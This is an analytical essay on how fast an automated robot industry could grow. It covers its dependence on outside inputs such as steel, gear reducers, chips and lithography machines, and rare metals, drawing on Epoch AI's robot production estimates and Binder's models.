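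Inputs that take a lot of equipment to make are thus expensive for a fast-growing industry to produce itself. Outsiders whose capital earns 5% a year lose only 0.1 machines by tying up the same two machines, so they could sell steel for little more than that loss plus the cost of their labour and ore. Both sides would gain from the trade.

The price of steel is unlikely to stay low. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, and that heavy demand would drive up the prices of both. Suppose steel starts at 0.5 machines and its price doubles whenever the industry's purchases double. In little more than a year the price passes 1.43, and the industry starts building steelworks to meet its further needs. Growth then settles at 0.71 and falls no lower, however expensive outside steel becomes, because the industry can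 make its own.

### When the outside supply stops growing

Now suppose that the industry cannot make steel at all, and that outsiders will sell it at most 200 units a year for 0.5 machines each. Starting with 100 machines, the industry grows at 0.9 a year and reaches the steel limit after 2.6 years, when it makes 1,000 machines a year. Any machines it adds after that stand idle for lack of steel. If the outsiders increase their supply by 3% a year, the industry's output also grows by 3% a year, and its doubling time rises from nine months to 23 years.

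If each machine needed only a tenth as much steel, the industry would reach the limit after 4.7 years, when it was making 10,000 machines a year. The saving therefore delays the limit by about two years, and growth afterwards is still 3%.

In Binder's simple model of a robot industry supplied by outside investors, by contrast, outside supplies changed the timing of growth but not its long-run rate. The industry could make every kind of good it received, so it never depended on further deliveries.

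How much outsiders will buy can also limit growth. In *Models of Growth with Imported Inputs*, Bardhan and Lewis (1968) studied a country that imports an input it cannot make and pays with exports, for which foreign demand grows at a fixed rate. They found that the country's capital grows in the long run at a weighted average of the growth rates of its workforce and foreign demand. Suppose the workforce grows by 3% a year and foreign demand by 2%. If imported inputs make up 20% of costs, labour makes up 50%, and a 1% cut in export prices raises export sales by 0.5%, capital grows by about 2.6% a year in the long run.

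This result changes if machines replace the workers. Labour's share of costs falls to zero, so Bardhan and Lewis's formula puts all the weight on foreign demand. The industry eventually grows only as fast as foreign demand, whether the imported input makes up 20% of its costs or 1%. Home capital can replace some of the import in the equations, but each extra machine adds less output when the amount of imports stays the same. They assume that the country never learns to make a substitute for the import. An industry that did so would escape the limit.

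### How many robots the world could make

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates how quickly robot makers could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that people still run the factories, so robots do not yet speed up their own production. The last two columns give yearly output at the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027.

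| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 | Clearly achievable | Ambitious but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | no estimate | no estimate |
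| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. If the trend continued, production would reach about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Four-legged robots have a more reliable record, since companies already use them for inspection and security, and Chinese makers sell simple models for about $1,600.

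Denain and Rivière also looked at earlier surges in demand. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the cases they considered most comparable, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Similar surges would give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for the established types of robot and 5 to 8 months for four-legged ones. The 1.4 to 2.2 range leaves out two of their cases. The yearly multiple for small attack drones rose by a factor of only 1.2 after Russia invaded Ukraine, while American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to 4.65-fold a year.

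**Factories.** A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They calculate that it would also take 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

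The floor space estimate is based on RoboFab, a factory of the American company Agility Robotics, and on the assumption that it would reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It now makes between 150 and 500. At that rate, 10 million robots would need at least 12 times as much space as estimated, though a new, half-empty factory is a poor guide to how much space a full one needs per robot.

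**Parts.** Most parts would not run short soon. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. Reducers are the scarcest part. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. A simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so each supply is enough for only 500,000 robots a year.

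The next table shows how many humanoids the world's output of each part could supply if no other product used that part. The last column shows how many doublings it would take to get there from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Doublings from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| Strain wave reducers, used in wrists and fingers | 1 million | 6.0 |
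| Torque sensors, high-resolution position sensors | 1.25 million | 6.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 6.6 |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2.5 million | 7.3 |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.9 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 8.2 |

Humanoid makers would reach 500,000 robots a year in two and a half years at the recent pace, or in four to seven years if output doubled every 10 to 16 months. In practice, they would run short of reducers before reaching that level, because industrial robots need the same ones.

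### Raising the ceiling

The most direct remedy is building more reducer plants. Reducers must be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms that chips do. Chinese firms are already expanding and accepting lower profits than the Japanese leaders. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under present plans. With a surge in demand, they think it could rise 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

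A fourfold increase in the supply of reducers adds only two doublings, and a thirtyfold increase adds about five. Even with more reducers, torque and position sensors would run out after another 1.3 doublings, so makers of all the parts in the table would have to expand together. Denain and Rivière think their figures for the parts listed below reducers are probably too low, because public data on those parts are scarce.

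Designers can also use fewer reducers. A robot on wheels needs no hips, knees or ankles. Warehouse work doesn't need complex hands, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. But the current version of Tesla's humanoid has about 50 actuators, the motor units that move its joints, in each hand. If most makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple, which would use up about one and a half doublings of the headroom.

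The third remedy is to use motors that produce enough turning force to drive a joint without gears. These motors would relieve the shortage of reducers, but they are heavier for the same strength and contain more magnet material, so they would add to the demand for rare earths.

### Factories where robots build robots

Robots already help build robots, but the process still depends on people and outside suppliers. Fanuc, a Japanese controller maker and one of the most automated robot makers in the world, has used its own robots to make new ones for decades. It makes its own motors and controllers but buys reducers, the part that Denain and Rivière expect to run short first, from specialists such as the Japanese company Nabtesco.

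RoboFab is much less automated, with a planned staff of 500. At that ratio of staff to floor space, factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need almost 800,000 workers, far more than Denain and Rivière's estimate, which allows for economies of scale. Even the larger number would matter little once robots could do the work. If one robot replaces four people, as Binder assumes, the factories would need 200,000 robots, which they could make in about a week. Automating final assembly would save many workers but would not increase the supply of reducers.

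A commenter on Feynman's *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine* suggested a different route to self-reproduction, in which humanoids enter existing factories and gradually replace the workers. This avoids Feynman's problem of fitting a whole machine shop into a box, since the factories and their suppliers already exist. The robots could then take over the reducer plants in the same way as the assembly lines.

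For now, robot makers have good reasons to buy parts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks advises them to use motors and battery cells already mass-produced for consumer products and electric cars, even if they don't fit the design perfectly. Such parts are cheaper, their supply is more stable, and they leave more room for production to grow. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, so if a humanoid needs 2 kilowatt-hours, batteries would not limit humanoid output until it had doubled about 16 times from its 2025 level.

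### The dispute about chips

Responding to Binder's first essay in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips would probably be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital, and that doing so every year with present technology might be difficult. Binder, posting as djbinder, answered that a larger chip industry could make up for long construction times (see the previous section). The reader replied that this depends on whether enormous spending can rapidly enlarge a very complex industry, and that chips could limit the fourth doubling even if they don't limit the first.

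A calculation supports Binder's point about construction times. Suppose an economy grows at 0.6 a year, and chip plants and their equipment make up 2% of its capital. If they take three years longer to build than everything else, the economy grows more than fivefold during those extra years, so it must start more than five times as many plants as it would without the delay. Growth falls from 0.60 to 0.55 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.15 years to 1.25. If chip plants made up 20% of the capital, the doubling time would be 1.7 years.

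Binder overstated his case in his later essay, writing that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. His earlier calculation implies that tenfold costs would lengthen the doubling time from 0.88 years to 1.5, which is still fast but a large change.

The supply of chips might not grow fast enough at any price. The obstacle is lithography. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer, reports that ASML ships only about 65 of its most advanced lithography machines a year. Each costs about $300 million and takes four to five months to assemble, and customers wait 12 to 18 months. The chip factory itself takes two to four years to build, and engineers then need another one to two years of trial production to get enough working chips from each disc of silicon. A single trial can take months because the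 disc goes through thousands of steps, and nobody can fully predict how they affect one another.

If the supply of lithography machines doubled every 1.2 years, Binder's headline pace, ASML or its rivals would have to ship about 21,000 a year after ten years. At 14% a year, the engineer's growth rate for advanced chip production, they would ship about 240. The engineer would change his mind if ASML went from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That would be a doubling about every 1.2 years, almost the same growth rate that Binder's calculation assumes.

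Chip supply is already holding AI companies back. A report from the American think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an executive at the chip designer Broadcom who called the capacity of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC a bottleneck. TSMC's chief executive also said the limit was its chip supply rather than electricity. Chipmakers are slow to expand because plants are expensive and take years to build, and earlier booms have left them with too much capacity, so part of the limit is a business decision. An automated industry could offer to pay for plants in advance, but it could not order TSMC or ASML to expand.

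Higher spending on chips has so far raised revenue much more than shipments of silicon. Deloitte's *Semiconductor Industry Outlook* put growth in chip revenue at 22% in 2025, while shipments of silicon wafers rose by only about 5.4%. Wafer shipments understate the growth in computing power, because makers can fit more of it onto each wafer. Infosys' *Semiconductor Industry Outlook 2026* cites an industry forecast that revenue will rise by about 90% in 2026, to $1.5 trillion. Deloitte also expected sales of phones and personal computers to fall that year because memory chips had become more expensive. AI companies can thus get more chips for a time by outbidding other users, but only until they are buying most of the supply.

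Another reader asked whether the problem applied to all chips or only to the most advanced. Makers can produce older types on simpler lithography machines, which Nikon and Canon also build. Those chips need more silicon and electricity to do the same calculations, but they could keep an industry growing. Binder's figure for tenfold costs gives a rough idea of the penalty. The reader who worried about chips is probably right about the first few doublings, when everyone depends on today's suppliers. Chips would limit growth permanently only if nobody could expand production of the older types either, and nobody in the dispute gave evidence for that.

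### What 398 industries can hide

Binder groups many products into one line of the table, which can also hide a shortage of a single product. Precision reducers, for example, share a line with ordinary industrial gears. In the equation, building more average gear factories can therefore increase the supply of reducers, although few such factories can make reducers for robots.

The table also doesn't show which country a product comes from. It counts what American factories buy from both American and foreign sellers. When Binder closes the economy to trade, the equation in effect assumes that American firms can make a Dutch lithography machine with the same methods and equipment they use for their other products.

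Some raw materials raise the same problem. Makers of strong magnets add dysprosium, a rare earth, so that the magnets keep working when hot. Dysprosium makes up 2–4% of the magnet's weight and comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that if magnet demand were five to ten times today's, producers would have to mine 50 to 100 times as much of the other rare earths as of dysprosium, and store or discard most of them. Magnets without rare earths hold about a tenth as much energy.

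Iridium is even scarcer. The world produces 7 to 8 tonnes a year, and one type of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt. The entire supply would be enough for fewer than 20 gigawatts a year. But an older type of electrolyser uses no iridium, so hydrogen production does not depend on it. Which metal's shortage is more serious depends on how good the substitutes are, which the metals' shares of costs do not show.

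Binder found his robot numbers broadly similar to those in the Epoch study. His model economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years at wartime hours, while Denain and Rivière thought factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 after a surge in demand. The comparison is loose because it sets a total against a yearly output. It also can't confirm that his model handles reducers correctly, since the model has no separate supply of them.

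### When to make an input and when to buy it

The break-even price shows whether buying is cheaper today. The industry must also predict when its needs will outgrow outside supply, and start building its own plants early enough to have them ready by then. If a plant takes L years to build and the industry doubles every D years, it should start building when its needs reach a fraction 2^(−L/D) of what outsiders can supply.

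| Time to build a home source | Start when the industry uses this share, doubling every 1.2 years | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 25% |
| 2 years | 31% | 6% |
| 4 years | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 0.3% | almost none |

If humanoid output doubles every six months and a reducer plant takes two years to build, the right time to start building one is when output reaches about 31,000 robots a year. That is less than one doubling above 2025 output, so robot makers who expect the recent trend to continue should already be building reducer plants. If they expect output to double every 1.2 years, they can wait until it reaches about 160,000 robots a year. At either pace, a lithography machine that might take ten years to develop is worth starting on almost immediately.

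An industry's own source of an input doesn't have to be efficient. Suppose an input accounts for 1% of the industry's capital, and making it at home takes ten times as much capital as an outside supplier needs. Making it at home lowers the industry's growth from 0.60 a year to 0.55. If the industry instead relies on an outside supply that grows by 3% a year, its own growth eventually falls to 3%. When an input is a small share of costs, it therefore makes sense to buy it while it is plentiful and to make it at home, even inefficiently, when it is not.

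When no home method exists for making an input, the industry has to find a substitute or redesign its products to use less of it. Stockpiling delays the shortage only briefly, because an industry growing at a constant rate uses as much of an input in each doubling period as in all earlier years combined. If the industry doubles every 1.2 years, a stock equal to everything it has ever consumed would last 1.2 years.
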